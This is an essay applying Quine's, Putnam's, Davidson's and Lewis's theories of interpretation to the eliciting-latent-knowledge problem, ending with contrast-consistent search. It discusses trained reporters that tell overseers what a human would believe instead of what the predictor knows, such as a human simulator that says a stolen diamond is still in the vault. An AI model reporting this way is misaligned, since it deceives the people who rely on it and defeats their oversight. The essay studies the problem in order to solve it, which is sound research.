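Quine used reinterpretations of this kind in "Ontological Relativity" (1968) to argue for the inscrutability of reference. He called the rule that replaces the objects a proxy function. It has to be one-to-one, like a permutation, but the replacements may come from outside the original domain. In a later definition, quoted in Reynolds's *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (1994), Quine adds that we must be able to specify the proxy of any object we can specify. A predicate that was true of certain things becomes true of their proxies, and the wording of every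 sentence stays the same.

Reynolds gives the example of a proxy function that maps London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, the moon to London, and everything else to itself. Under this mapping, "London" refers to Everest, and "is foggy" is true of anything that is the proxy of a foggy thing. "London is foggy" is therefore still true exactly when London is foggy, even though "London" refers to a mountain.

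Evans's objection to rabbit parts does not apply here, because each thing has only one proxy. The proxies of white rabbits are exactly the things that are both proxies of white things and proxies of rabbits.

Reynolds objects instead that the reinterpretation fits people's behaviour less well than Quine claimed. To state the new reading of "London is foggy", a translator has to mention London's proxy, Everest. Someone who saw fog over London but received strong evidence that Everest had never existed would accept "London is foggy" and reject the translation. The translation also implies that London has a proxy, which the original does not. Defining the proxy as Everest if Everest exists, and as London otherwise, would remove the first difficulty but not the second. Both are awkward for Quine, who based his argument on the evidence available to a translator. They do not affect the equivalence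 above, which concerns when sentences are true, not what people would accept on misleading evidence.

### From one night to every possible situation

The table covers a single night. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam showed how to reinterpret words so that a sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. His example is "A cat is on a mat", and he lets the extensions of "cat" and "mat" depend on the circumstances:

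- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. The sentence is true because of the cherry.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual extensions. The sentence is true because of the cat.
- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks. The sentence is false because nothing can sit on a quark.

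The reinterpreted sentence is thus true in exactly the situations in which a cat is on a mat. An appendix to the book gives a general version, which applies a permutation to the extensions that the predicates have in each situation, instead of fixing the new extensions once for all situations. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates this version with three words and five objects.

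### Building an interpretation to order

The permutation argument rearranges an existing interpretation, whereas Putnam's model-theoretic argument starts with a set of sentences and constructs a model of them. In logic, a model of a set of sentences is an interpretation that makes them all true.

*Models and Reality* (Putnam 1980) begins with a puzzle about set theory. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if a theory in a standard logical language has any model, it has one whose objects can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly forever. Yet it is a theorem of set theory that the real numbers cannot all be numbered this way. These results do not contradict each other, because the list that numbers the model's "real numbers" is not one of the objects in the model. But it follows that the axioms alone do not single out the sets mathematicians meant to describe.

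Putnam then extends the point to the whole of science. Suppose scientists had an ideal theory, one that was consistent, agreed with every observation and had every other virtue they look for. Because it is consistent, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that it has a model. That model may consist of numbers or other unsuitable objects. But if the theory has a term for every observable thing, we can replace whatever the model assigns to each of these terms with the real thing, and adjust the predicates to match. The resulting model is correct about everything observable and also makes the rest of the theory true.

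Putnam calls the requirement to match observation an operational constraint, and he calls requirements on the theory itself theoretical constraints. If nothing else determines what our words refer to, a model that meets both kinds of constraint and makes the ideal theory true is as good as any other, and it makes no sense to suppose that the theory might still be false. The permutation argument doesn't have this consequence, because it leaves false sentences false. Constructing a model can make a sentence true even if it is false on its ordinary reading, provided that no observation contradicts it.

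One natural reply is that causes determine reference, so "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is only more theory. We could add it to the ideal theory and then use a new model to reinterpret the word "causes" along with everything else. This answer works against someone who offers the causal theory as another set of sentences to make true, but it is less convincing against someone who holds that actual causal relations fix reference, whatever anyone writes about them. Van Fraassen (1997) recounts in *Putnam's Paradox* that David Lewis replied by distinguishing natural classes of things from arbitrary ones.

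Putnam thought it was a mistake to treat a language we already know how to use as if it still needed an interpretation: "We interpret our languages or nothing does." He therefore did not conclude that "cat" might refer to dogs. This may reassure English speakers about their own language, but it helps less with a computer's internal states, which Putnam also discusses. Cognitive psychologists often suppose that the brain is a computer with an internal language, sometimes called mentalese. Putnam points out that if such a computer's program refers only to what is inside the computer, the program does not determine which external things the symbols stand for.

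### Labelled scenes and the next scene

Suppose a reporter used the permuted interpretation and recalculated the extensions in each new situation. If the robber leaves with the diamond, only the camera remains in the vault. The permutation sends the camera to the robber, so the extension of "is in the vault" is now {robber}. "The diamond" still refers to the camera, which is not in that set, so the reporter correctly answers that the diamond is not in the vault. The owner would never lose a diamond by relying on this reporter, even though its words refer to the wrong objects.

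A second reporter is simpler and much more dangerous. It uses "the diamond" to refer to the camera and "the camera" to refer to the diamond, but leaves "the robber" and both predicates unchanged. Its training data consist of three scenes, and someone has labelled all six sentences in the table for each scene. The diamond and the camera sit still in the vault in all three, while the robber paces outside in one, stands outside in another, and walks about inside in the third.

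The second reporter confuses the diamond with the camera, but it still gets all 18 labels right because whatever is true of the diamond in these scenes is also true of the camera. The confusion matters once the robber carries the diamond out.

| Scene | Is the diamond in the vault? | Permuted names and predicates | Diamond and camera swapped, predicates unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber pacing outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
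| Robber standing outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robber walking about inside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robber leaving with the diamond | No | No | Yes |

In the last scene, the second reporter gets four of the six sentences wrong. It answers that the diamond is in the vault and not moving, and that the camera is moving and has gone.

With three objects and two predicates, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible situations. The swap gives correct answers to all six questions in the 16 situations where the diamond and the camera are alike in both respects. No number of labels from those 16 would expose the swap, but a full set of labels from any one of the other 48 would. The first reporter gives correct answers in all 64, so no label could count against it.

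The second reporter is therefore a case of underdetermination, because further evidence would show that it is wrong. The first is a case of Quine's inscrutability of reference, which makes no difference to any yes-or-no answer. Putnam's arguments are alarming for elicitation only if we treat the two cases as the same. But preserving truth in every situation is a demanding condition, and we cannot confirm that a reporter meets it by scoring a finite number of answers.

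The second reporter's failure illustrates the general result from which Friedl and colleagues derive their impossibility theorem. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. If the objectives differ substantially in other situations, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one there. In the toy example, reporting on the diamond and reporting on the camera are two such objectives. Preferring simple reporters would not help much here, because the swapped dictionary is exactly as long as the correct one.

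The human simulator also meets Putnam's operational constraints. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search that accepts any mapping from the predictor's Bayes net to the human's may find the human simulator.

### Cheap model-theoretic truth

ELK can be restated as a problem in logic. The predictor's net is a domain, the labelled answers are a set of sentences, and the reporter supplies an interpretation that connects English words to parts of the net. Training then searches for an interpretation that makes the labelled answers true. But there are usually many such interpretations, and in most of them "diamond" refers to the wrong part of the net. Sentences are easy to make true if one is free to choose what their words refer to, which is the problem of cheap model-theoretic truth.

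Guaranteeing that the reporter is an honest translator would not solve the problem if "honest" means only that it never changes a sentence's truth value under its own interpretation. Suppose a thief has left a fake diamond and fooled the labeller into writing "yes". A reporter could predict that the labeller would answer "yes", then choose an interpretation for that scene that makes "The diamond is in the vault" true, perhaps by letting "the diamond" refer to the camera. Its answer would be true under that interpretation, but it would also be the answer a human simulator would give.

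Another reporter of this kind could use a single dictionary for every scene. If the predictor models the people watching the screen, the reporter can connect "The diamond is in the vault" to the part of the net that represents whether they will believe it. This is a more plausible outcome of training, because the reporter does not have to construct a new interpretation each time.

In ordinary translation, speakers of either language can object to a bad rendering. The predictor cannot, so the labeller's answers are the only feedback, and training fits the interpretation to them. More labels and penalties for complexity would eliminate many accidental matches, such as a dictionary that connects "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, but not necessarily a general procedure for choosing interpretations that make the labeller's answers true.

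The argument is convincing as an account of what honesty requires. A translator must preserve truth values under the intended interpretation, and logic alone does not determine which interpretation that is. The argument is weaker as a prediction about training, because it treats a neural network as if it contained neat true-or-false propositions, and because constructing a dictionary to justify the labeller's answer has no benefit once the reporter has computed that answer. Training might produce a reporter that constructs such dictionaries without first simulating the labeller, but that is a conjecture.

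One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the work of experts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts carry out its computation. The reporter would answer questions about particular pieces of the predictor, and its score would depend on whether its answers matched an expert's conclusions from examining the same piece. Training would include small and large pieces, in the hope that the reporter would learn the experts' methods well enough to apply them to the whole network.

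The proposal also uses the predictor's history. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Similarly, researchers could watch for new concepts as the predictor trains. If the next batch of data will teach the predictor to recognise cats, they know roughly when to look for a cat detector, and can follow that part of the net as it changes. The reporter would receive the earlier states of each part along with their earlier interpretations.

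This would encourage the reporter to use the structure of the net, which labels about the vault do not do. But the reporter would still learn from a finite set of human judgments, so it could reproduce the experts' systematic mistakes or learn to predict their verdicts. A sudden change in the predictor's concepts could also break the historical chain. The remedy provides much richer evidence, but experts still have to be able to recognise a correct interpretation.

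### When the predictor is mistaken

Another limitation of labels about the vault is that they reward true answers, while the aim is to learn what the predictor believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and informed agent will give true answers exactly when it gives honest ones.

Outside those conditions, accurate labels can penalize a correct translation. Suppose a faulty sensor leads the predictor to conclude that the diamond has gone, while the owner can see for certain that it is still there. The direct translator answers "no" and is marked wrong, although it has reported the predictor's belief correctly. A mapping that connected "the diamond" to the camera would answer "yes" and score better. A false answer might therefore mean that either the mapping or the predictor is wrong, and we can't tell which from the label.

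## How does an interpreter work out belief and meaning together?

Anyone interpreting another person's speech has the same trouble telling a false belief from a wrong translation. People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means in their language and partly because of what they believe about the world. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, compares holding a sentence true to the joint effect of two forces. An observer who sees only the effect cannot work out either force.

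Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller, rear mast stands. Your friend may have misjudged its position and so have a false belief about the boat, or may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. Davidson finds the second explanation more plausible if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view. People reinterpret each other's words like this all the time to avoid attributing unreasonable beliefs.

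The yawl case is easy because you and your friend already share nearly all your other words. Davidson used the term "radical interpretation" for understanding a stranger without any such help.

### From sentences held true to truth conditions

Davidson's interpreter starts by noting which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Take a German speaker who says "Es regnet", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The interpreter's reasoning goes through three stages:

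1. The speaker holds "Es regnet" true on Monday at noon, and it is raining nearby at the time.
2. After many such observations, the interpreter concludes that the speaker holds "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining nearby.
3. The interpreter infers that "Es regnet", as this speaker uses it, is true if and only if it is raining nearby.

Quine's linguist pairs the German sentence with an English one, whereas Davidson's interpreter uses English to describe the situation in which the German sentence is true. Davidson also connects sentences to rain and rabbits themselves, while Quine connected them to patterns of stimulation.

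### A theory that covers every sentence

The interpreter cannot observe every sentence, because a language contains infinitely many. Davidson reasoned that people could learn a language in a finite time only if the meaning of each sentence depended on a limited stock of words and rules. An interpreter should therefore look for a finite theory from which the truth condition of every sentence follows. He took the form of this theory from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for formal languages. For each sentence *s* of the speaker's language, the theory should imply a statement of the following form, which philosophers call a T-sentence:

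$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, gives such a theory for a small fragment of French. Four of its axioms are enough to show how it works:

1. "Jean" refers to John.
2. "Marie" refers to Mary.
3. A sentence that consists of a name, "aime" and another name is true if and only if what the first name refers to loves what the second refers to.
4. A sentence that consists of "Ce n'est pas le cas que" and another sentence is true if and only if that other sentence is not true.

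To find the truth condition of "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie", the interpreter begins with the outermost construction. By axiom 4, the whole sentence is true if and only if "Jean aime Marie" is not true. By axiom 3, "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if whatever "Jean" refers to loves whatever "Marie" refers to. By axioms 1 and 2, "Jean" refers to John and "Marie" refers to Mary, so the whole sentence is true if and only if John does not love Mary. Since axiom 4 also applies to sentences that already contain a negation, these few axioms give truth conditions for infinitely many sentences.

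Tarski required the sentence that replaces *p* to translate *s*. Davidson could not require this, because the interpreter is still looking for a correct translation. He required only that the T-sentences be true and that the whole theory fit the evidence about which sentences speakers hold true.

Requiring T-sentences to be true is a stronger test than it may seem, because an interpreter has to derive them from axioms about individual words, and those axioms also apply to other sentences. For example, the T-sentence "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, because snow is white and grass is green, but nobody would learn any German from it. To derive it, an interpreter would need suitable axioms, perhaps one on which "Schnee" refers to grass and another on which "weiss" applies to green things. Those axioms fail when a German speaker points to a snowdrift and says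 "Das ist Schnee", because they imply that the speaker is calling it grass.

Other mistranslations are harder to expose. In 1976 the philosophers John Foster and Brian Loar pointed out that an interpreter could add an irrelevant truth to any axiom. "Jean dort" would then be true if and only if John is sleeping and the earth moves. Davidson held that T-sentences must be laws, which apply to hypothetical cases as well as actual ones. This rules out the addition about the earth, since John could have slept even if the earth didn't move. But it does not rule out "John is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4", and Ludwig concludes that being a law is not enough. The owner of the SmartVault could tolerate such an addition because it never changes an answer. It was a more serious problem for Davidson, who wanted the theory to show what sentences mean.

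### Holding belief steady

When the interpreter moves from "holds true" to "is true", they assume that the German speaker is right about the rain. Without this kind of assumption, the evidence fits endless combinations of meaning and belief. For example, "Es regnet" could mean that the moon is made of cheese, if the speaker believed this whenever it rained.

In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis traces Davidson's solution to Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician who faced a similar problem with two unknowns in decision theory. Ramsey held one fixed and solved for the other. Davidson holds belief fixed with the principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is largely consistent and right. If a speaker says "Es regnet" when it is raining, the speaker presumably believes that it is raining, and the sentence presumably expresses that belief.

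This gives only a first approximation. Suppose the speaker also says "Es regnet" indoors, when a garden sprinkler is spraying the window. The interpreter would usually do better to keep the truth condition "it is raining" and attribute a mistake that anyone might have made than to change the condition to "it is raining or a sprinkler is spraying the window". Davidson expects interpreters to weigh simplicity, the speaker's social background and common-sense knowledge of how people go wrong. As Ellis explains, an interpreter who agrees with the speaker has little need for the concept of belief, which becomes important when the interpreter has to make sense of an error.

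No rule determines when to revise the meaning and when to attribute a false belief. If someone regularly calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can take the person's "blue" to mean green, or conclude that the person is wrong about the colour of emeralds. Davidson accepted either choice, as long as the interpreter makes matching adjustments elsewhere.

### Coherence and correspondence

Davidson later separated charity into two principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes one of them, the principle of coherence, as the assumption that a speaker reasons according to the laws of logic. This assumption helps the interpreter recognise words such as "not" and find the logical structure of the language, sometimes before knowing what a given sentence is about.

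The principle of correspondence is the assumption that the speaker believes what the interpreter would believe in the same position. It applies best to remarks about things in plain view. When a sentence is further removed from observation, a sensible speaker can more easily believe something the interpreter thinks is false. In this form the principle is close to Richard Grandy's principle of humanity.

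A speaker can satisfy one of these principles and violate the other. A conspiracy theorist may be perfectly consistent but wrong about nearly everything, while someone with an accurate view of their surroundings may have contradictory opinions about politics. Coherence cannot rule out the dictionary that swaps "the diamond" and "the camera", because its answers never contradict each other. Correspondence counts against it only once the robber carries the diamond out in plain view, when the swap would make the predictor wrong about something obvious.

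Correspondence also leaves open which part of the surroundings a sentence is about. Every remark has a long chain of causes, and Davidson later proposed to select one of them by bringing in a second person. On his proposal, if two people respond in similar ways to the same thing, their thoughts are about the common cause. Ludwig doubts that this helps much, because the responses of two people watching television news have many common causes, including the picture on the screen, the broadcast signal, and events in the newsroom and in some distant country.

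People who label videos for the SmartVault are in this position. In ordinary scenes, the diamond and its image on the screen both cause them to answer "yes", and adding a second labeller in front of the same screen would not reveal which of the two the answer is about. Ludwig allows that an interpreter could narrow the choice by relying on interests that all humans share. But that gives up Davidson's aim of interpreting speakers purely from the outside, and it is doubtful that a predictor would share those interests.

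### Why charity is not a courtesy

Davidson argues that interpretation requires charity, so even a strict interpreter cannot withhold it: "Charity is forced on us." To conclude that the German speaker is wrong about the rain today, an interpreter must already know that "Es regnet" is about rain, and can know this only from occasions when the speaker was right. An interpreter who assumed from the start that the speaker was mostly wrong would have no way to work out what any of the speaker's sentences were about. Charity still leaves room for disagreement, and it provides enough agreement for the interpreter to tell what a disagreement is about.

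The principle of coherence has a similar justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson holds that having thoughts at all requires a good deal of consistency, so if an interpreter cannot find that consistency in someone's behaviour, there is nothing to interpret.

Davidson also drew the stronger conclusion that nobody who speaks a language could be mostly wrong about their surroundings. This does not follow merely from what interpreters need to assume, just as a witness is not made honest by the fact that a detective may have to trust them to begin an investigation. Davidson needs the further premise that a fully informed interpreter could recover everything there is to meaning and belief.

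In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross (2012) defends this premise against the objection that it conflicts with people's special knowledge of their own minds. But Gross suggests that psycholinguistics and neuroscience may provide relevant evidence that neither the interpreter nor the speaker can readily observe. Ellis finds that Davidson offers little independent support for the premise. There is therefore a much stronger case for using charity to begin interpreting than for treating it as a guarantee that speakers are mostly right.

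### Adding desires

Holding a sentence true is an all-or-nothing attitude, and it does not show what a speaker wants. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson therefore brings in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. He explains that a choice depends on both how much people value the possible outcomes and how likely they think those outcomes are. The interpreter again has to work out two unknowns, here values and probabilities, from one kind of observation, the person's choices.

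Ramsey had shown how to separate belief from desire. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and does not care for its own sake whether a certain coin lands heads. They can choose between a bet that pays tea on heads and coffee on tails, and a bet that pays the reverse. If they are indifferent, they must consider heads and tails equally likely. An interpreter can then use the coin to measure their desires. If they are also indifferent between juice for certain and an even chance of tea or coffee, then they value juice halfway between the two. Once the interpreter knows these values, other bets can show how likely the person considers other events.

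Ramsey's experimenter has to describe the bets in words that the person understands, which a radical interpreter cannot do. Davidson replaced the bets with preferences about which of two sentences should be true, since an interpreter might detect such a preference without understanding either sentence. He used a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability *d* of a sentence measures how welcome it would be to learn that the sentence is true. A sentence that is certain to be true has a desirability of zero, because it is no news at all. Before people find out whether *s* is true, the good and bad news they might receive must balance:

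$$P(s)\,d(s) + P(\text{not-}s)\,d(\text{not-}s) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(s) = \frac{d(\text{not-}s)}{d(\text{not-}s) - d(s)}$$

If the desirability of *s* is 1 and that of its negation is −3, then the speaker considers *s* 75% likely. Its truth would be only mildly good news because the speaker already expects it.

The interpreter must first find out which sentences are negations of others. Davidson proposed to do this by looking for a connective that means "not both", which should affect preferences in a distinctive way. One can then define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of this connective. The interpreter can then estimate how strongly the speaker believes each sentence and wants it to be true, and work out what the sentences mean from the circumstances in which those beliefs change.

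This gives the interpreter much richer evidence than a list of sentences held true. But it works only if the speaker's preferences are very consistent, and real people's often are not. Davidson held that belief, desire and meaning have to be understood together. He did not think he had reduced any of them to the others, and he held that no behavioural or neurological description could replace them.

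### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more information. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, notes that the paper began as a response to Davidson. Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about an ordinary man named Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what causes what. From these facts we have to work out his beliefs and desires, as expressed in both our language and his, and the meanings of his sentences.

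Lewis was asking how, and to what extent, the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind and language, not proposing a practical method. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean. If the physical facts leave any of these open, it is indeterminate.

Our common-sense theory of how people work links the physical facts to the mental ones. Lewis holds that a set of beliefs, desires and meanings is Karl's if it fits this theory well enough. He states the theory as six constraints, and adds that some may be redundant and others may be missing.

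| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what we think he should, allowing for errors that his evidence and training would explain. |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he behaves. |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of the people he talks to. |
| Generativity | A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of Karl's sentences. |
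| Manifestation | Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. |
| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours. |

Lewis thought Davidson's original method relied too heavily on language. The method balances charity against generativity and uses the triangle principle to connect Karl's sentences with ours, but it does not use truthfulness, and it does not use Karl's behaviour beyond speech to determine his beliefs. Lewis preferred to start from all of Karl's behaviour, with speech as just one kind, and to use rationalization and charity to work out his beliefs and desires. He would then use truthfulness and generativity to work out what Karl's sentences mean.

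The yawl example shows why the order might matter. Suppose your friend sketches the passing boat and draws the rear mast where it stands on a ketch. The drawing makes sense if your friend wants an accurate picture and has seen the mast correctly. You can then conclude, without hearing any more words, that your friend uses "yawl" to mean something different. A predictor offers less evidence of this kind because all it does is forecast video.

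### Can an interpreter recognise "holding true" first?

Davidson's evidence, which is the sentences a speaker holds true, may seem to depend on the meanings he set out to explain. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, acknowledge that holding a sentence true is already an attitude to its meaning. The method would be circular if an interpreter had to understand a sentence to detect that a speaker holds it true.

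Davidson replied that we can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing which truth they take it to express. This is plausible in simple cases. A tourist can often tell that a market trader is insisting on something without understanding a word of it. But Davidson says little about how to detect the attitude of holding true in general. Ludwig describes knowledge of this attitude as an intermediate stage, which Davidson assumes an interpreter could reach from more basic evidence about behaviour.

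Lewis saw that part of the circle remains. People sometimes lie or keep secrets, so an interpreter needs to know something about their beliefs and desires before taking their words at face value. In reconstructing Davidson's method, Lewis dealt with this by successive approximation. The interpreter uses charity to make a first guess at what Karl believes and wants, and sets aside the remarks that Karl would then have a reason to make insincerely. The interpreter treats the other remarks as sentences Karl holds true, and uses them to work out meanings and better estimates of his beliefs and desires. If these estimates change which remarks look insincere, the interpreter repeats the process until the results are stable.

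This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, since scientists often solve for several unknowns in the same way. But Lewis expected a stable result only if small errors in the first guess made little difference, and a stable result could still be wrong. For example, an interpreter who began by attributing human beliefs to a human simulator would find no insincere statements to set aside.

### Would the constraints fix a single answer?

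Lewis distinguished several ways in which the physical facts might leave Karl's mind or language indeterminate. He accepted that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what the individual words refer to, as Quine's examples had shown. He also accepted that there may be no interpretation that fits all six constraints perfectly, and that different compromises might then be equally good. One of his examples is a compulsive thief with confused desires.

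David Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit every constraint perfectly and still disagree about a speaker's beliefs, desires or truth conditions. A proof that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. Davidson was more relaxed about rival interpretations, which he compared to different temperature scales.

Lewis called his position a credo, and it is not an argument. No counterexample could refute it, because he would treat any counterexample as evidence of a missing constraint. His position is more reasonable as advice to keep looking for constraints, but it gives the owner of the SmartVault no assurance that we already have enough of them.

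Lewis (1983) added in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that we should interpret Karl as a member of a kind. He compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator in which a certain physical state normally means that a particular number is in register 17. If one calculator has a defect that changes the effects of this state, the state still means the same thing, because we interpret it by its role in calculators of that model. Likewise, the best interpretation of Karl is the one that follows from the best scheme for interpreting people like him, even if another interpretation would fit Karl better in isolation.

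This allows for malfunctions, but it also creates another source of indeterminacy, because Karl belongs to many kinds and the best scheme may depend on which one we choose. The same would be true of a neural network, which we could group with its exact copies or with every network of the same design. Lewis considered Karl's attitudes indeterminate where the best schemes conflict. He suggested we could then attribute to Karl only what all those schemes agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them assigns to him.

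## What does charity recommend when the machine knows more than we do?

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity assumes that a speaker is mostly right, but can judge what is right only by the interpreter's own beliefs. This does little harm when the two know about the same amount, but it is a serious problem in the SmartVault, where the owner wants to learn what the predictor has picked up that people have missed.

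Suppose the owner compares two reporters on 100 scenarios. In 90 of them, people who watch the video reach the right conclusion about the diamond. In the other 10, a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera so well that no human could detect it. The predictor has modelled all 100 correctly, so the direct translator always gives the true answer. The human simulator gives the answer people would give, so in the 10 tampering cases it wrongly reports that the diamond is there.

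| Reporter | Answers that agree with human judgement | Answers that agree with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 90 | 100 |
| Human simulator | 100 | 90 |

A rule that maximises agreement with human judgement picks the human simulator. The owner would prefer to use the last column but cannot fill it in without knowing which 10 scenarios involve tampering. The rule also gets worse as the predictor gets better. If the predictor detected 30 thefts that humans could not, the direct translator would score 70, because it would lose a point for each of those thefts it reported, even though these are the answers the owner needs.

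Counting agreements is cruder than anything Davidson proposed and closer to the original principle of charity, which N. L. Wilson introduced in 1959 for deciding what a name refers to. Wilson's rule was to choose the referent that makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (Jackman 2003) defends a version of this rule and distinguishes it from Quine's and Davidson's principles. Philosophers have since proposed several refinements, and each can be tried on the same 100 scenarios.

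### Forgiving mistakes that we can explain

Davidson's interpreter makes little of an understandable error, such as mistaking a sprinkler for rain. The owner could treat the direct translator's 10 disagreements in the same way and give each of them partial credit *c*, between 0 and 1. The direct translator then scores

$$90 + 10c \le 100$$

This repair can never favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Excusing all of the direct translator's disagreements with us would only produce a tie, because the human simulator has none to excuse.

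It is also hard to justify crediting the predictor with knowledge the owner lacks. In the tampering cases, the video shows a diamond in good light, and the predictor seems to deny that it is there. To the owner, this looks like the kind of blunder that usually means the translation is wrong. The owner could excuse it only if they already suspected that the predictor had evidence the camera was unreliable.

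### An interpreter who knows everything

Davidson later imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would cause a speaker to assent to each sentence. This interpreter would still rely on charity, and so would find the speaker mostly right by correct standards. Davidson used the idea to argue that nobody could be mostly wrong about the world.

An omniscient interpreter would use the last column of the table and choose the direct translator. But to do the same, the owner would have to know where the diamond was, and would then not need a reporter. The thought experiment is more useful as an account of what makes an interpretation correct than as a method for finding a correct one.

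Even as an account, it goes wrong if the interpreter only counts truths. Suppose the predictor also makes mistakes in 12 of the 90 ordinary scenarios. The direct translator reports those mistakes faithfully and now scores 88 against the facts, while the human simulator still scores 90. An omniscient interpreter who maximised truth would choose the human simulator and credit the predictor with beliefs it does not have. Davidson's interpreter could avoid this by using knowledge of what causes the speaker's assent, but then the causes would settle the matter rather than charity.

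### What would a person in its position believe?

In 1973, Grandy objected that charity sometimes makes people right by accident. Suppose Paul arrives at a party, sees a man drinking from a martini glass, and remarks that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The glass contains water, and the man is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who follows charity would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, since this makes the remark true. It is much more sensible to conclude that Paul has made a natural mistake about the man in view.

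Grandy's principle of humanity is to attribute to a speaker the beliefs we would have in their position, much like Lewis's version of charity.

The principle of humanity gives different recommendations for the SmartVault depending on how we describe the predictor's position. If the predictor is in the position of someone watching the video, a person in its place would believe that the diamond is safe, so the principle counts the human simulator as correct in all 100 scenarios. If its position includes everything it learned in training about cameras, circuits and thieves, a person who knew all that might conclude that the diamond had gone, in which case the principle would favour the direct translator.

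The second description is better, because the predictor does have that training. But to apply it, the owner must work out what someone would believe after learning things that no human has learned. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reject a similar standard for language models because it is hard to tell which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet, and much easier to test whether its beliefs are true.

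### Counting knowledge instead of truth

A rule of interpretation that maximises truth would credit Stone Age people with many truths of quantum mechanics if that fit the structure of their language. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, proposes that reference instead maximises knowledge, an idea he developed further in 2007. Stone Age people had no way of knowing about quantum mechanics, so on his proposal an interpretation is no better for reading truths about it into their remarks.

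This rule favours the direct translator in the original 100 scenarios. On the direct translator's mapping, the predictor has 100 true beliefs about the diamond, and they are true because it worked out what happened. On the human simulator's mapping, 10 of its beliefs are false, so at most 90 count as knowledge.

Knowledge maximisation also counts against the dictionary that swaps "the diamond" and "the camera", even in scenes where all its answers are true. Its answers about the diamond come from states that track the camera, so they would be lucky guesses rather than knowledge.

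Of the repairs so far, this one best explains why the direct translator is correct. It is also the hardest to apply, because the owner would have to know both where the diamond is and which of the predictor's states depend on its location. Williamson accepts that the principle does not explain how we know anything in a particular case. *Interpretation and knowledge maximization* (2012) argues against the principle even as a theory of content, and against two fallback positions that Williamson's discussion suggests.

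### Looking for beliefs that cohere

An interpreter can check whether beliefs are consistent without knowing whether they are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, to use an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, but anyone confident that the number is even should not also be confident that it is odd. Davidson regarded this demand for coherence as part of charity, and it seems to be what an interpreter needs when the machine knows more than the interpreter does.

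Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned the demand into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". Call the two texts *x*⁺ and *x*⁻.
2. Give both texts to a language model and record its activations.
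3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to remove the trivial difference between the two groups.
4. Train a probe, a small separate model that takes an activation and outputs a probability *p* that the text is true.

Training adjusts the probe to reduce the following loss over *n* questions:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

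The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the other term penalises low confidence. A probe that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. One that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Calculating the loss doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

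Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, leaving out one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. Reading the answer from the model's own output, after correcting for its bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

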